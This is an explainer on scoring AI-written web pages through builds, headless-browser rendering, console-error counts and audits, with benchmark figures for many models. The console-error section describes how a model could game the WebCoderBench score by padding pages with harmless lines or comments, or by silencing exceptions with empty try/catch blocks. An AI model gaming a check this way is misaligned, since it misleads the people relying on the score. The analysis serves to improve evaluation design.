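# Scoring AI-written front-end code with browser rendering, linters and audit tools

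## What is scored, and the order in which the checks run

Front-end code is the code in a website or web application that runs in the user's browser. Large language models now write a good deal of it from plain requests such as "make me a to-do list". The people who build and compare those models have far more generated pages than anyone could try by hand, so they score the pages with software. Some of that software is older than the models. A linter reads source code without running it and reports rule violations. Lighthouse, an open-source tool from Google, loads a page in Chrome and scores it from 0 to 100 in several categories. Axe-core is an open-source engine of accessibility rules, which test whether people with disabilities can use a page. A newer kind of check uses an agent, a language model that acts through tools, to click through the page as a visitor would. Each measurement,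 such as the number of errors a page logs while loading, is a signal, meaning a piece of evidence about quality that may be weak.

### What the model delivers

In the simplest case, the model returns a single HTML file that a browser can open directly. The file normally combines three languages. HTML provides the page's content and structure, such as headings, paragraphs, buttons and images. CSS sets its appearance, including colours, sizes and positions. JavaScript, a programming language, controls its behaviour, such as what happens after a click.

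As the browser reads the HTML, it builds the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of page elements in which a list contains its items and an item contains its text and its button. The browser draws the page from this tree. Scripts can change the tree, so after a minute of use it may differ greatly from the file that the model wrote. A to-do list, for example, is empty until a script adds items. A tool that reads the file can therefore judge a page differently from a tool that reads the DOM. The test procedure in *LongWebBench* (2026) uses the DOM. It opens each generated file in a headless browser, which is a real browser engine that runs without a visible window under the control of a program. A script then goes through the tree and numbers everything a user could operate, including form controls, elements marked as buttons and elements over which the cursor turns into a pointing hand.

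Larger requests call for a project, a folder of files that the browser cannot run directly. The code may use a framework such as React. Its libraries must be downloaded, and a build tool such as Vite must then translate and bundle it. Any of these steps can fail before there is a page to test. Benchmarks differ in how much of this process they include. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) accepts only plain HTML, since framework code complicates automated analysis, so a high score on it is no evidence that a model can produce a project that builds. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) accepts both plain HTML and projects made with several common tools. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) gives a model up to five hours to produce a complete application, with a database and often a login and payments.

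### The order of the checks

A scorer that uses every kind of check usually runs them in this order:

1. Read the source. The scorer confirms that the expected files are present and runs linters over them. Nothing executes yet.
2. Build. For a project, the scorer installs the libraries, runs the build tool and starts a local web server. A single HTML file skips this step.
3. Render. A headless browser opens the page, builds the DOM and takes a screenshot.
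4. Record errors. The browser keeps a log for developers, the console, and the scorer counts the error-level messages in it.
5. Audit. Lighthouse and axe-core test the rendered page against fixed lists of rules on speed, good practice and accessibility.
6. Operate the page. A script or an agent clicks, types and submits, and something then decides whether the right thing happened.

Rendering and error recording happen during the same page load. Few scorers run all six steps. For example, *WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) checks the source, builds and renders the site, and collects the console log, but never interacts with the page. Its last step uses a judge model, a vision-language model that rates the screenshots.

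Many scorers use the early steps as gates, pass-or-fail checks that end the scoring or set the whole score to zero. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' *LiveEvalBench* (2026), the agents that inspect the code and try out the interface run only if the build succeeds. If an application does not start, Tran and colleagues mark all its tests as failed. *AAAWorld* (2026), a benchmark of browser games, has six gates, which check, among other things, that the game is reachable, not blank and free of blocking errors. A game that fails any gate scores zero, and the rest go on to a 41-item checklist.

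### What the checks cost

Reading source code typically takes seconds of processor time. Building is slower because of the downloads, and Wang and colleagues shorten it by putting common libraries in every project folder in advance. Rendering and auditing need a running browser for some seconds, perhaps a minute. None of these steps requires a language model, so each page costs almost nothing to check.

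Operating the page with an agent costs more because nearly every step requires a model call. Tran and colleagues report a cost of $0.093 per workflow with one model controlling the browser and $1.48 with another, where a workflow is a short task such as creating an account, posting a message and signing out. Each application has between 6 and 23 workflows, so a full test costs from about $0.56 to $34. But the cheaper model agreed with human testers on only 36% of the individual steps, compared with 86% for the more expensive one.

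A check's running time can matter more than its price. *A11yLTLNav* (2026) compares two ways of finding accessibility faults on 31 live websites. An agent-driven checker took about 558 minutes per site and $2.04 in model fees, while a checker that explored the sites without a language model took about 30 minutes and had no model fees. Live sites are probably bigger than most generated pages, but small artefacts also take time to test. In *WebGameBench* (2026), testing one generated browser game took 31 to 35 agent turns on average, with a two-hour limit.

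These prices are the usual reason for running cheap checks first. If the early checks cost *c* per page, the last one costs *C*, and a share *p* of pages reaches it, the average cost per page is *c* + *pC*, compared with *c* + *C* when every page gets every check. The saving depends on how many pages fail early. Before training, the small model in WebGen-R1 produced sites that rendered 30.56% of the time, so stopping early would save about 69% of the cost of the last check. After training, 95.89% rendered, and the saving falls to 4%. The strongest current models leave very little to save. Liu and colleagues could deploy all but 9 (2.4%) of the 369 applications that Claude Opus 5 wrote for WebCraftBench.

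The order still makes sense for such models, for a different reason. The later checks depend on the earlier ones. An agent cannot click a button on a page that never appeared, and an accessibility audit of a blank page would report few problems. If the build broke, that also explains why everything after it failed.

### What the score is for

The resulting number has four main uses, and they put different demands on it.

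The most visible use of scoring is to rank models. A benchmark sends every model the same requests and publishes a table of results, as WebCoderBench does for 12 models and two agents. Because each model is evaluated only once, a benchmark can afford an expensive last step. The 473 workflows in Vibe Code Bench's test set, at $1.48 each, cost about $700 per model. Above all, a ranking needs checks that apply the same standard to every model's pages.

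A score can also be used to filter training data. Someone collecting generated pages to train a future model can discard those that do not build, do not render or score below some threshold. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter to its own benchmark items, requiring every code repository to compile and render in headless Chromium without fatal errors before a person reviews it. Such a filter can be crude, because losing some good pages matters little as long as plenty remain.

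The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces several answers to the same request, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Every answer needs a score, so the price per page matters far more than in a benchmark. At Vibe Code Bench's average of nine or ten workflows per application, the more expensive agent costs about $14 per application, so testing 10,000 applications during a training run would cost $140,000. Jiang and colleagues leave out the operating step because they consider browser agents too expensive, slow and unreliable for training. As a result, their reward can fail to penalize a button that looks right but does nothing.

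Finally, an agent can use the checks as feedback while it is still working. The score itself is the least useful part of that feedback. In *TeleGen*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with generated applications that passed 61.7% of 647 browser tasks. One round of repair by a coding agent that was told which tasks had failed raised this to 67.7%. In a second version, one agent first added logging statements to a copy of each application, and another condensed the logs into a short brief on what had happened between the click and the failure. Repair with that brief raised the pass rate to 76.2%. Both versions used the same tasks for repair and re-testing, so neither figure shows how the applications would do on tests the agent had not seen. The two results can still be compared fairly, and the difference suggests that much of the value of feedback lies in knowing where a failure began.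 *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which browser failures go back to the coding agent as structured repair reports. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (2026) has a module that replays a sequence of actions in a real browser and collects a log, as well as a screenshot after each action that succeeds.

Agents do not necessarily run such checks unprompted. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of coding agents that had built 90 websites and found no accessibility check in any log, although nearly half of the logs with readable reasoning mentioned accessibility at least once. Tran and colleagues found that models that used the browser more during development also scored higher (a correlation of 0.72 across 16 models).

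### Why there is no answer key

Much of programming is simple to score because the right output is known. A function that sorts a list either returns the sorted list or does not. Some web tasks are nearly as simple to score. If the job is to reproduce a screenshot, a program can compare the new page with the original. "Make a meal planner" is harder to score because very different pages can meet the request. One good planner might show the week as a grid into which the user drags recipes, and another might offer a menu for each day. A test script that looks for a button labelled "Add recipe" would fail a good page whose button reads "New dish". *From Runnable to Shippable* makes the general point that scripted tests assume a known implementation, whereas element structures, labels and navigation differ from one generated application to the next.

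Real requests often leave out details. The 369 requests that Liu and colleagues took from live traffic for WebCraftBench have a median length of 105 characters, and 63.4% of them are not fully specified.

One way round the problem is to make the request less open. Huq and colleagues had agents build a meal planner from a 680-word prompt and nine data files, and wrote 19 rules for what the finished site should do. Lei and colleagues have a language model play product manager and expand short requests into design documents. This makes testing easier, but it partly changes the task, since users also want the model to work out what a vague request means. Another way is to write a checklist of properties that any acceptable answer should have, without specifying how to achieve them. WebCraftBench uses 5,088 such criteria, about 14 per request. Somebody has to write and check the criteria for each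 new request, and a judge model or an agent has to decide whether each one holds. Several public leaderboards instead ask people to vote on pairs of pages, but votes are slow and expensive to collect. *Cookie-Bench* (2026) presents its agent-based scoring, which needs neither a reference page nor a checklist, as an affordable substitute for human votes.

General-purpose tools avoid the difficulty because they check only for qualities that any page should have, such as legible text, fast loading and no logged errors. A linter or Lighthouse can therefore score any page with no preparation, and WebCoderBench uses Lighthouse and the linters ESLint, Stylelint and HTMLHint for part of its score. The main weakness of these tools is that they don't check whether the page matches the request. If the request was for a meal planner, a tidy page with a heading but no planner could do very well on all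 of them.

### The sample page

One small page will serve as a common example for all the checks. It is invented for illustration, and no model wrote it. It is a to-do list of 300 lines in a single HTML file, with a photograph across the top. A visitor can type a task and add it, tick it off, click Delete to remove it, or click Export to save the list as a file. The page looks finished, but it has four faults:

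- (a) The Delete button has no code behind it. A click does nothing, and no error appears.
- (b) The label text is too pale: light grey (`#aaaaaa`) on white.
- (c) The code behind Export uses a variable, `taskList`, that does not exist anywhere in the file. The list is really called `tasks`. JavaScript looks up a name only when it reaches the line in question, so the error occurs when somebody clicks Export and not before.
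- (d) The photograph is a 2 MB image and the largest element on the page.

These faults are common. Lei and colleagues studied more than 200 real submissions from V0, a service that generates web pages with AI, together with related bug reports. The 11 common defect types they identified include controls that have stopped working and poor colour contrast. Huq and colleagues found contrast failures on all 90 of their generated sites. In WebCraftBench, Liu and colleagues list code that breaks only after a click among the defects that stopped their agent from exploring an application further. Oversized images are a familiar problem on hand-written pages too. Each later section applies its own check to this page and gives the result.

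## Building the page and rendering it in a headless browser

A headless browser can open a single HTML file directly, but a project has to be running as a site first. Jiang and colleagues then open each of the site's routes (addresses within the site, such as `/settings`) and take a screenshot. The scorer makes choices at every step from installation to screenshot, and a bad choice can cause problems that look just like the effects of bad code.

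### From project files to a running site

Installation starts from `package.json`, which lists the libraries a project needs, often with a range of versions for each. In the template that Jiang and colleagues use, `^18.3.1` allows any later release of React 18. The same project can therefore build one month and fail the next because a library has changed. Keeping fixed copies of the libraries prevents this.

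In production mode, the build tool processes every file the site uses and stops at the first serious error. In development mode, it runs a server that translates a file only when the browser requests it, so a syntax error on a page that nobody opens goes unnoticed. A scorer that uses the development server will therefore pass some projects that cannot be built for production.

Benchmarks also differ in how much of the project the model has to write, which makes their render rates hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues supply the build configuration and the routing skeleton, and the model adds only the pages and components. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models start from an empty workspace. Lei and colleagues had four models do the same tasks in plain HTML and in two frameworks, React and Vue. When the task was to write a new site, all four scored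 highest with plain HTML. The researchers think this is partly because plain HTML needs no build tools.

Once the site is running, data saved during earlier tests can interfere. Local servers usually share one address, `localhost`, and browsers store data by address. If the scorer reuses a browser session, a to-do app may open with the previous app's tasks in it. Tran and colleagues avoid this by giving each application an isolated environment and each workflow a fresh browser session.

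Many React sites consist of one HTML file and a script that renders whichever route the visitor requests. Opening `/settings` directly on a simple file server returns "not found" because there is no file at that path, even though the link on the home page works. Opening only the home page avoids this false error but misses routes that really are broken.

### Deciding when the page is ready

A browser builds a page gradually, so the scorer must decide when to take the screenshot. Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers from a program, offers four moments. Checkly's *Why "page.goto()" is slowing down your Playwright tests* timed them on one example page:

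| Playwright option | What it waits for | Time on the example page |
|---|---|---|
| `commit` | the server's response begins to arrive | 62 ms |
| `domcontentloaded` | the browser has read the HTML and built the DOM | 159 ms |
| `load` | the resources included at the start, such as images, have arrived | 10.1 s |
| `networkidle` | the network has been silent for 500 ms | 12.6 s |

Every `waitUntil` option except `commit` can stall on a single stuck request. Taking the screenshot at `domcontentloaded` is quick, but BrowserStack's *Waituntil Option in Playwright* warns that the page may still look unstyled or lack its images. A judge model given that screenshot will mark down a design that was fine.

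Waiting for `load` solves that problem, but many applications fetch their data only afterwards, so a dashboard may still show only a spinner when the event fires. Waiting until network requests stop catches many of these cases. However, some pages never stop sending requests, such as a share-price page that fetches new figures several times a second. The browser-testing documentation from the software company Grafana discourages the option for this reason. With the default time limit of 30 seconds, the scorer would record a timeout for such a page even if it was complete after one second. The linter Biome has a rule against the option, *noPlaywrightNetworkidle (JavaScript)*, which describes it as unreliable. Puppeteer, a similar library, has a more tolerant variant that allows up to two open connections, as Packt's *Waiting for the page to load* explains.

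Biome recommends waiting for a specific element instead. That suits developers who test their own page and know what should appear. It doesn't suit scoring open-ended requests, where the page might contain a table, a calendar or a map. The practical compromise is to wait for `load`, add a fixed delay and set an upper limit on the total wait. If the delay is too short, the scorer captures loaders and half-finished animations. Each extra two seconds of delay adds about five and a half hours of browser time over 10,000 pages.

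*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a screenshot of each page when it has loaded, then again one and two seconds after loading. The later screenshots capture charts that are slow to appear, and animation shows up as differences between screenshots, which a single screenshot could not provide. The method still misses changes that happen after two seconds or require a click.

### Window size, clock and the extent of the picture

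Most scorers use a desktop window (Tran and colleagues set theirs to 1920 by 1200 pixels), so they miss pages that break on a phone, a very common fault. In *Does It Render Everywhere?*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had eight AI tools recreate web pages from screenshots and opened the results in nine combinations of browser and device. Of 203 pages, 139 (68%) broke visibly in at least one combination, compared with 24 of 60 pages written by people (40%). Nearly all the breakage came from the change between desktop and phone, and only 1% of the generated pages failed solely because of a difference between browsers. A scorer would therefore catch far more faults by adding a second screen width than by adding a second browser.

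The most common cause, found in 46% of the broken pages, was a missing or misused viewport tag, a line of HTML that makes a phone lay the page out at the phone's own width. Without it, the phone lays the page out at desktop width and shrinks the result until the text is too small to read. Desktop browsers ignore the tag, so the scorer has to switch on the browser's phone emulation to detect this fault; narrowing the window is not enough. The template of Jiang and colleagues already contains the tag, so their sites should rarely have the problem. The tools in Guo and colleagues' study are also no longer the newest, and their share of broken pages ranged from 26% for V0 to 100% for GPT-5.1 with a direct prompt.

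Testing a page at a second viewport width need not add much time. Guo and colleagues wrote a program that compares a page's DOM and screenshots from two environments in 0.127 seconds. It caught 89% of the faulty pairs on pages it had not been tuned on.

The scorer also chooses how much of the page to capture. A screenshot of the window alone leaves out everything below the fold. Li and colleagues capture the full length of the page instead, but if a page reveals its content as the visitor scrolls, the lower sections may come out empty because nobody has scrolled.

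A page that shows today's date, a countdown or a random quotation looks different each time it is rendered, so its score may change too. Li and colleagues use fixed seeds for timers and animations so that the same code always produces the same picture.

### What counts as a failed render

The usual summary of this step is the valid render ratio:

valid render ratio = sites that build and display without an execution failure ÷ all sites generated

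A page normally fails if the build stops with an error, the page exceeds the time limit, or the browser shows a blank page. A blank page often has a small cause, so it does not mean that most of the code is bad. If a React component throws an error while rendering and no other code catches it, React removes the whole page, whereas the same error in a plain HTML page leaves the headings and text in place.

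Scorers use different criteria to decide whether a page has rendered successfully. *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026), a benchmark of data dashboards, requires that the page loads without an error, that the data it needs arrives and that the first screenshot is not blank. Without the data requirement, a neat frame around empty charts would pass. Li and colleagues reject a page if any required screenshot is invalid.

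Lei and colleagues distinguish degrees of failure. If a project does not build, it scores zero for both function and appearance. If only some pages render, the judge scores appearance on what is visible and function on what it can reach. If the site renders but crashes later, it keeps the appearance score from its first screen, and every function the judge can no longer test gets zero. A yes-or-no ratio would count each of the last two cases as either a full success or a complete failure.

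### Failures caused by the test set-up

The scoring setup can cause failures itself. The most familiar involve the public content servers from which many pages load fonts and libraries. Scorers often cut off internet access for safety, so a page that needs a charting library from one of these servers shows no charts. Wang and Deng prevent this by answering requests for common libraries with local copies. Li and colleagues replace outside fonts and images with local files, but their sandbox also blocks inline scripts, which are written directly in the HTML file. This would stop all the JavaScript on a single-file page such as the sample to-do list, and would leave a page blank if a script generates its content.

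If a package is missing because the code uses a library that `package.json` does not list, the model made the mistake. If the library is listed but the download service was unreachable, the set-up failed. Missing fonts are harder to recognise as a set-up problem, because a bare Linux machine without Chinese or emoji fonts draws empty boxes in place of those characters, which makes correct code look broken in the screenshot.

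Working pages can time out on a slow machine, especially when it runs dozens of browsers at once. Tran and colleagues count a test run that times out as failed. This rule is simple and applies equally to all models, but it penalizes them for some delays that the machine caused. A mismatch between a model's output format and the test software can wrongly penalize a model on a larger scale. When Meng and colleagues' test software could not read one model's output on one benchmark, they recorded "N/A" instead of zero.

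Several checks help to separate the two kinds of failure:

- Run a page that is known to work, such as the unmodified template. If it fails too, the set-up is at fault.
- Repeat the failed run on an idle machine. A syntax error comes back every time, whereas a network fault or a timeout caused by load usually disappears.
- Read the first error in the log. An unknown variable points to the code, and a refused connection points to the network.
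- Open the page once with internet access. If a library still does not load, the model probably invented its address.

The scorer can then record set-up failures separately. In *WebGrader* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a site that does not build or render fails all its tests, but a fault in the testing software gives the verdict "inconclusive", which is left out of the average. Of 12,124 verdicts, 3.09% were inconclusive. These verdicts should be checked, because a page that freezes the browser could be recorded as inconclusive instead of failing.

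False alarms can be rare with precautions in place. Wang and Deng inspected 70 dashboards that had failed to render or failed when a program replayed a series of clicks, and confirmed that the model was at fault in 67.

### Rendering and function in 16 models

Jiang and colleagues measured rendering and function on WebGen-Bench, a benchmark of 101 website requests with 647 test cases. An agent checked how the sites behaved, for example by clicking buttons and submitting forms, and the functional success rate is the share of sites that passed. WebGen-R1-7B is the small model they trained.

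| Model | Valid render ratio (%) | Functional success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebGen-R1-7B | 95.89 | 29.21 |
| GPT-5 | 90.43 | 46.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.05 | 46.13 |
| GPT-4o | 85.71 | 21.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.00 | 57.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.33 | 36.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.09 | 43.91 |
| o3 | 81.08 | 42.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.42 | 18.69 |
| o4-mini | 56.52 | 27.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.86 | 30.25 |
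| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 32.81 | 6.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.56 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 23.81 | 9.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.50 | 3.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.86 | 2.54 |

Across the whole table, models whose sites render more often also have higher functional success (correlation 0.84). Most of that correlation comes from the gap between weak models, which do badly on both measures, and strong ones. Among the eight models that rendered more than 80% of their sites, functional success ranges from 21.60% to 57.72%. The correlation within this group is −0.33, which with so few models is no evidence of a link in either direction.

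A site that does not render also fails the behaviour checks, so dividing the functional success rate by the valid render ratio gives the share of rendered sites that work. That share is about 71% for DeepSeek-R1, 51% for GPT-5 and 30% for WebGen-R1-7B. More than half of DeepSeek-R1's sites failed to render. WebGen-R1-7B rendered more than twice as many sites as DeepSeek-R1, but its functional success rate was almost the same.

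These shares are rough because the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of sites out of 101. For example, 95.89% fits 70 sites out of 73, whereas 97 out of 101 would be 96.04%. The percentages seem to be based on fewer sites, and perhaps on different ones for different models.

In WebGen-R1, a single model's render ratio and functional success also changed by very different amounts at each stage of training. Learning from 600 example sites left the render ratio practically unchanged, at 30.69%, but raised functional success from 1.59% to 20.08%. Reinforcement learning then tripled the render ratio, while functional success rose only to 29.21%. Measuring only the render ratio would therefore hide the first improvement and exaggerate the second. A failed render is strong evidence that a site does not work, but a successful render is mainly a reason to test the site further.

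### Whether current models still fail to render

The 15 models that Jiang and colleagues compared with their own date from 2025 or earlier. Chen and colleagues tested newer ones on the same 101 requests. All of Claude Opus 4.8's sites rendered, and its functional success rate was 68.20%. GPT-5.5 and the small model Qwen3-8B each had 91 sites render, but their functional success rates were 62.44% and 14.92%. (These rates count single test cases and give half credit for partial success, so they are not comparable with those in the table.) After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on example sites, its functional success rate more than doubled to 33.62%, but its render ratio fell to 62.38%, so a score based only on rendering would have shown a decline.

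The two studies disagree about the models they both tested. Jiang and colleagues report render ratios of 56.52% for o4-mini and 12.50% for Qwen3-8B, while Chen and colleagues report 89.11% and 90.10%. Qwen3-8B's scores differ by about 78 points, so most of the gap must come from the set-up. One possible cause is the limit on reply length. Jiang and colleagues limited their own model's output to 8,192 tokens (word fragments). If the same limit applied to the other models, one that reasons at length could reach it before finishing its files. Whatever the cause, render ratios from different papers should not be combined in one ranking.

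For ordinary websites, render failure almost no longer separates the strongest models. Meng and colleagues report that, of 647 test cases, the share that failed because the site did not start was 0.0% for GLM-5.3, 0.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Their accuracy on the same cases was, in the same order, 26.5%, 46.4%, 55.3% and 43.2%, so GLM-5.3 had the lowest accuracy even though its sites always started. *EvoWeb* (2026), in which agents extend an application through a series of requests, similarly attributes 2.2% of Claude Fable 5's failed tests to build errors and crashes, compared with 13.7% to 17.3% for three other Claude models. Wrong values and styling make up a larger share of Fable 5's failures than of the others'.

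Render rates still differ between models on harder pages. In Wang and Deng's benchmark, where a model writes a complete dashboard in one attempt and cannot repair it, they range from 63.3% for Kimi K2.7 Code to 85.8% for GPT-5.5. Even there, render rate is a poor guide to overall quality. Grok 4.3 rendered 84.2% of its dashboards but came last when a judge model compared dashboards in pairs. GLM-5.2 rendered 74.2% and came second among the models. Wang and Deng also inspected 30 dashboards that had run without errors and found defects in 21, such as false figures or missing analyses.

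### The sample page

The sample to-do list passes this step and counts as a valid render. The browser reads the file, the `load` event fires once the photograph has downloaded, and the screenshot shows a complete page.

None of the four faults affects that result. The dead Delete button and the broken Export code only show up after a click, and the rendering step doesn't click anything. The pale labels are in the screenshot, but a test for blank pages does not measure contrast. The 2 MB photograph could cause a problem if the scorer captured the page at `domcontentloaded`. The screenshot might then have an empty space at the top because the photograph had not finished loading, and the scorer would wrongly treat the space as a fault in the page.

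## Recording console and runtime errors

A page can render properly even when some of its code fails. Many of these failures appear in the browser's console as error-level messages, called console errors. Their effect on the score depends on which events the scorer listens to, when it starts listening and how it scores the errors.

### What the browser reports

The scorer can capture five kinds of event:

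- Messages that the page logs itself. A developer can write `console.error("Could not save")` anywhere in the code, and the browser prints it whether or not anything is wrong.
- Uncaught exceptions. JavaScript throws an exception when it cannot carry out an instruction, for example because a variable does not exist. If no code catches the exception, the browser logs an error and abandons that piece of code.
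- Unhandled promise rejections. A promise is an object that stands for a result still to come, such as a server's reply. If the operation fails and no code deals with the failure, the browser logs an error.
- Failed network requests. The server may be unreachable, or it may answer with an error code such as 404 ("not found").
- Browser warnings, for example about a feature that browsers will soon drop. Scorers usually ignore these. In WebCoderBench, Liu and colleagues count only messages at the levels ERROR and SEVERE, and Lei and colleagues tell their judge not to deduct points for warnings.

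The number of errors is a poor measure of how badly a page is broken. If an exception stops a script near the top, the lines below it never run. Those lines may connect the buttons to their code, so one error can stop every button from working. Fixing that error may raise the count, because the rest of the script then runs and can produce errors of its own.

### Attaching the listeners

Playwright and Puppeteer pass these events to listeners, which are functions that the scorer registers and the library calls each time the event occurs. Puppeteer's *PageEvent enum*, the library's list of events, includes these:

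| Event | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| `console` | the page logs a message, or throws an error or a warning |
| `exception` | an exception goes uncaught in the page or in one of its workers |
| `requestfailed` | a request fails outright, for example by timing out |
| `response` | a server answers, with any status code |
| `issue` | Chrome's developer tools report an issue (experimental) |
| `error` | the whole page crashes |

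A scorer that relies only on `requestfailed` will not detect a missing image, because Puppeteer treats a 404 response as a completed request. The scorer also has to check response status codes. Adding up `console` and `exception` events may count one exception twice, since it can trigger both.

A listener receives only events that occur after the scorer attaches it. A page's scripts can start running while the browser is still reading the HTML, so many errors occur in the first fraction of a second. If the scorer opens the page before attaching the listener, it misses those errors and may give a broken page full marks. The example in Playwright's *WebError* documentation, which covers uncaught exceptions, therefore attaches the listener before opening the page. The example in Playwright's *Events* follows the same order when it waits for a network request.

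Since version 1.56, according to Playwright's *Page*, a scorer can retrieve a page's last 200 console messages after they have been logged. That is probably enough for most pages. But a fault in code that runs on every animation frame, typically 60 times a second, can produce 200 messages in just over three seconds. The earliest error, which often explains the rest, then drops out of the list.

Liu and colleagues use Selenium, an older library that can collect the log itself and return it to the scorer on request. They also clear cookies and stored data before each test.

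### Turning errors into a score

WebCoderBench relates the number of errors to the length of the code:

errors per 1,000 lines = errors ÷ lines × 1,000

score = max(0, 100 − 20 × errors per 1,000 lines)

Suppose a page logs one error. If the page has 100 lines, the rate is 10 and the formula gives 100 − 200, so the score is 0. With 300 lines, the rate is 3.33 and the score is 33. With 1,000 lines, the rate is 1 and the score is 80. Any page of 200 lines or fewer scores 0 with a single error.

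Dividing by length makes some sense, since a longer program has more places where something can go wrong. But an exception that disables every button is just as bad for the user in 1,000 lines as in 300. The formula also lets a model raise its score without fixing anything. Adding 700 harmless lines to a 300-line page with one error raises its score from 33 to 80. If comments count as lines, padding with them could help twice, because another WebCoderBench metric gives points for comments. A page with all its code on a few long lines scores 0 after a single error.

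WebGen-R1, by Jiang and colleagues, uses a simpler rule that gives a site 1 if its console and runtime logs contain no errors, and 0 otherwise. Padding and repeated messages don't affect this score. However, a missing icon can lower the score as much as an exception that stops the whole page, and a model gets no credit for reducing ten errors to one. These flaws do limited harm because the score has little weight in the training reward.

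Lei and colleagues use a graded rule in WebCompass. An agent opens the page, checks the console and network log, and awards up to 10 points, deducting 5 for JavaScript errors and 3 for a missing file. A white screen scores 0. The table shows the results of applying all three rules to some invented pages, with each WebCompass deduction assumed to apply once.

| Page | WebCoderBench (0–100) | WebGen-R1 (0 or 1) | WebCompass (0–10) |
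|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lines, no errors | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 300 lines, one exception | 33 | 0 | 5 |
| 1,000 lines, one exception | 80 | 0 | 5 |
| 1,000 lines, one exception logged 50 times | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 300 lines, one missing image | 33 | 0 | 7 |
| 300 lines, one exception that leaves the screen white | 33 | 0 | 0 |

A missing image lowers the WebCoderBench and WebGen-R1 scores because Chrome logs it as an error. Only the WebCompass rule distinguishes between a missing image, an exception and a white screen.

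### False alarms

Browsers may request a tab icon, `favicon.ico`, even when the page doesn't mention one. If the server has no such file, Chrome can log a 404 error. On a 200-line page, that error alone would reduce the WebCoderBench score to 0.

A sandbox without internet access produces more of these errors, because each blocked external file can trigger a console message, even if it is an analytics script that doesn't affect the visitor.

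One fault can also log many errors. A page that throws the same exception on every animation frame logs about 120 errors in two seconds, so the count depends mainly on how long the scorer leaves the page open.

React also produces false alarms. In development mode, it reports many warnings through `console.error`, for example when list items lack unique keys. The production build omits these checks, so a scorer can get different error counts for the same code depending on whether it uses the development server or the production build.

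Finally, some logged errors are signs of careful programming. An application that catches a failed save, informs the user and logs the details for the developer scores lower than one that catches the same failure and does nothing.

### Faults that leave no error

The browser logs an exception only when code tries to do something impossible. Clicking a button with no code behind it logs no exception because nothing runs. A wrong total doesn't appear in the log either, because it is still a valid number. Lei and colleagues give the example of a visual effect that should follow the mouse pointer but works only while the user holds the mouse button down, even though the code runs without error.

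Code can also hide its own errors. JavaScript's `try`/`catch` construct runs one block of code and, if that block throws an exception, runs another. If the second block is empty, the exception goes unrecorded and the feature still doesn't work. This is an easy way to lower an error count without fixing anything. WebCoderBench might reward it twice, because a separate metric checks whether functions that seem to need error handling contain the construct, not what the construct does.

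The published results show no evidence that models benefit from this. Of the 14 models and agents that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-4o had the best average for error handling and the worst for console errors. GPT-5-High had the worst average for error handling but was above average for console errors.

Many errors appear only after a click. Neither WebCoderBench nor WebGen-R1 clicks anything while it records, so both miss them. If the browser times out on a page that never finishes loading and a metric yields no score, Liu and colleagues leave the page out of that metric's average instead of giving it 0, because extreme values would distort the comparison. As a result, a serious failure may go unpenalized.

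### Making the count more reliable

A filter list removes errors that are harmless or that the set-up caused, such as a missing favicon or a blocked analytics script. The list needs to be narrow, because a filter that drops every failed request would also hide a missing script that the whole page depends on. Sometimes the scorer can prevent the error instead. Playwright can intercept a request and supply its own reply, so a scorer could answer the favicon request with an empty icon.

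To avoid counting repeats, the scorer treats messages as one error if they have the same text and come from the same place in the code. Playwright has provided the file address, line and column of each uncaught exception since version 1.60. In the example of one exception logged 50 times in 1,000 lines, counting it once raises the WebCoderBench score from 0 to 80. Before comparing messages, the scorer must strip out values that change, such as times or item numbers.

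The scorer has to keep recording while a script or an agent operates the page, because some errors appear only after a click. The agent that Lei and colleagues use for newly generated sites does this, and keeps the console log alongside screenshots as evidence for its scores. Playwright can clear its stored messages and page errors, so a scorer that clears them after the page loads and again after each click can tell which action caused which error.

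Recording errors while an agent uses the page makes the score depend on how much of the page the agent tries. An agent that opens ten menus has more chances to trigger an error than one that opens two. A large application that works well may therefore collect more errors than a small one where the agent soon gets stuck.

Error listeners cannot detect a button with no click handler, because clicking it raises no error. Chrome's debugger can pause on caught exceptions, so it could in principle detect those that the code catches and discards. But libraries may throw and catch exceptions in normal operation, so this method adds new false alarms.

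### How often errors coincide with failures that users notice

Direct measurements of this seem to be scarce. The indirect evidence suggests that most faults a user would notice leave no console error.

In WebCompass, Lei and colleagues had a language model sort every lost point by type of fault. They instructed it to check first for a crash or a console error that stopped a feature from working, and only then to consider whether the feature was missing or wrong. In tasks where models had to add features to an existing site, missing features made up 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's faults and incomplete features another 30%, so crashes and blocking console errors can account for at most 30%. For one of the smaller Qwen models, missing features alone made up 76%, which leaves at most 24% for crashes and blocking console errors.

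When writing new sites, weaker models had many basic failures, including console errors, while a larger share of the stronger models' faults were in layout and styling. Error counts are therefore likely to become less informative as models improve. Consistent with this, Wang and Deng found defects in dashboards that ran without errors.

WebCoderBench allows a rougher comparison between models. One of its metrics, functional alignment, has a language model read the code and check it against a list of required functions. Across the 12 models (excluding the two agents), this metric has a correlation of 0.75 with the console-error score. Without GPT-4o, which is last on both, the correlation falls to 0.13. GPT-4o's low console-error score may also be partly due to the formula, which would penalize it if its pages were shorter than those of other models.

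Jiang and colleagues got similar results with a model whose training reward depended partly on error-free logs. Nearly all its sites rendered, but fewer than a third passed the behaviour checks.

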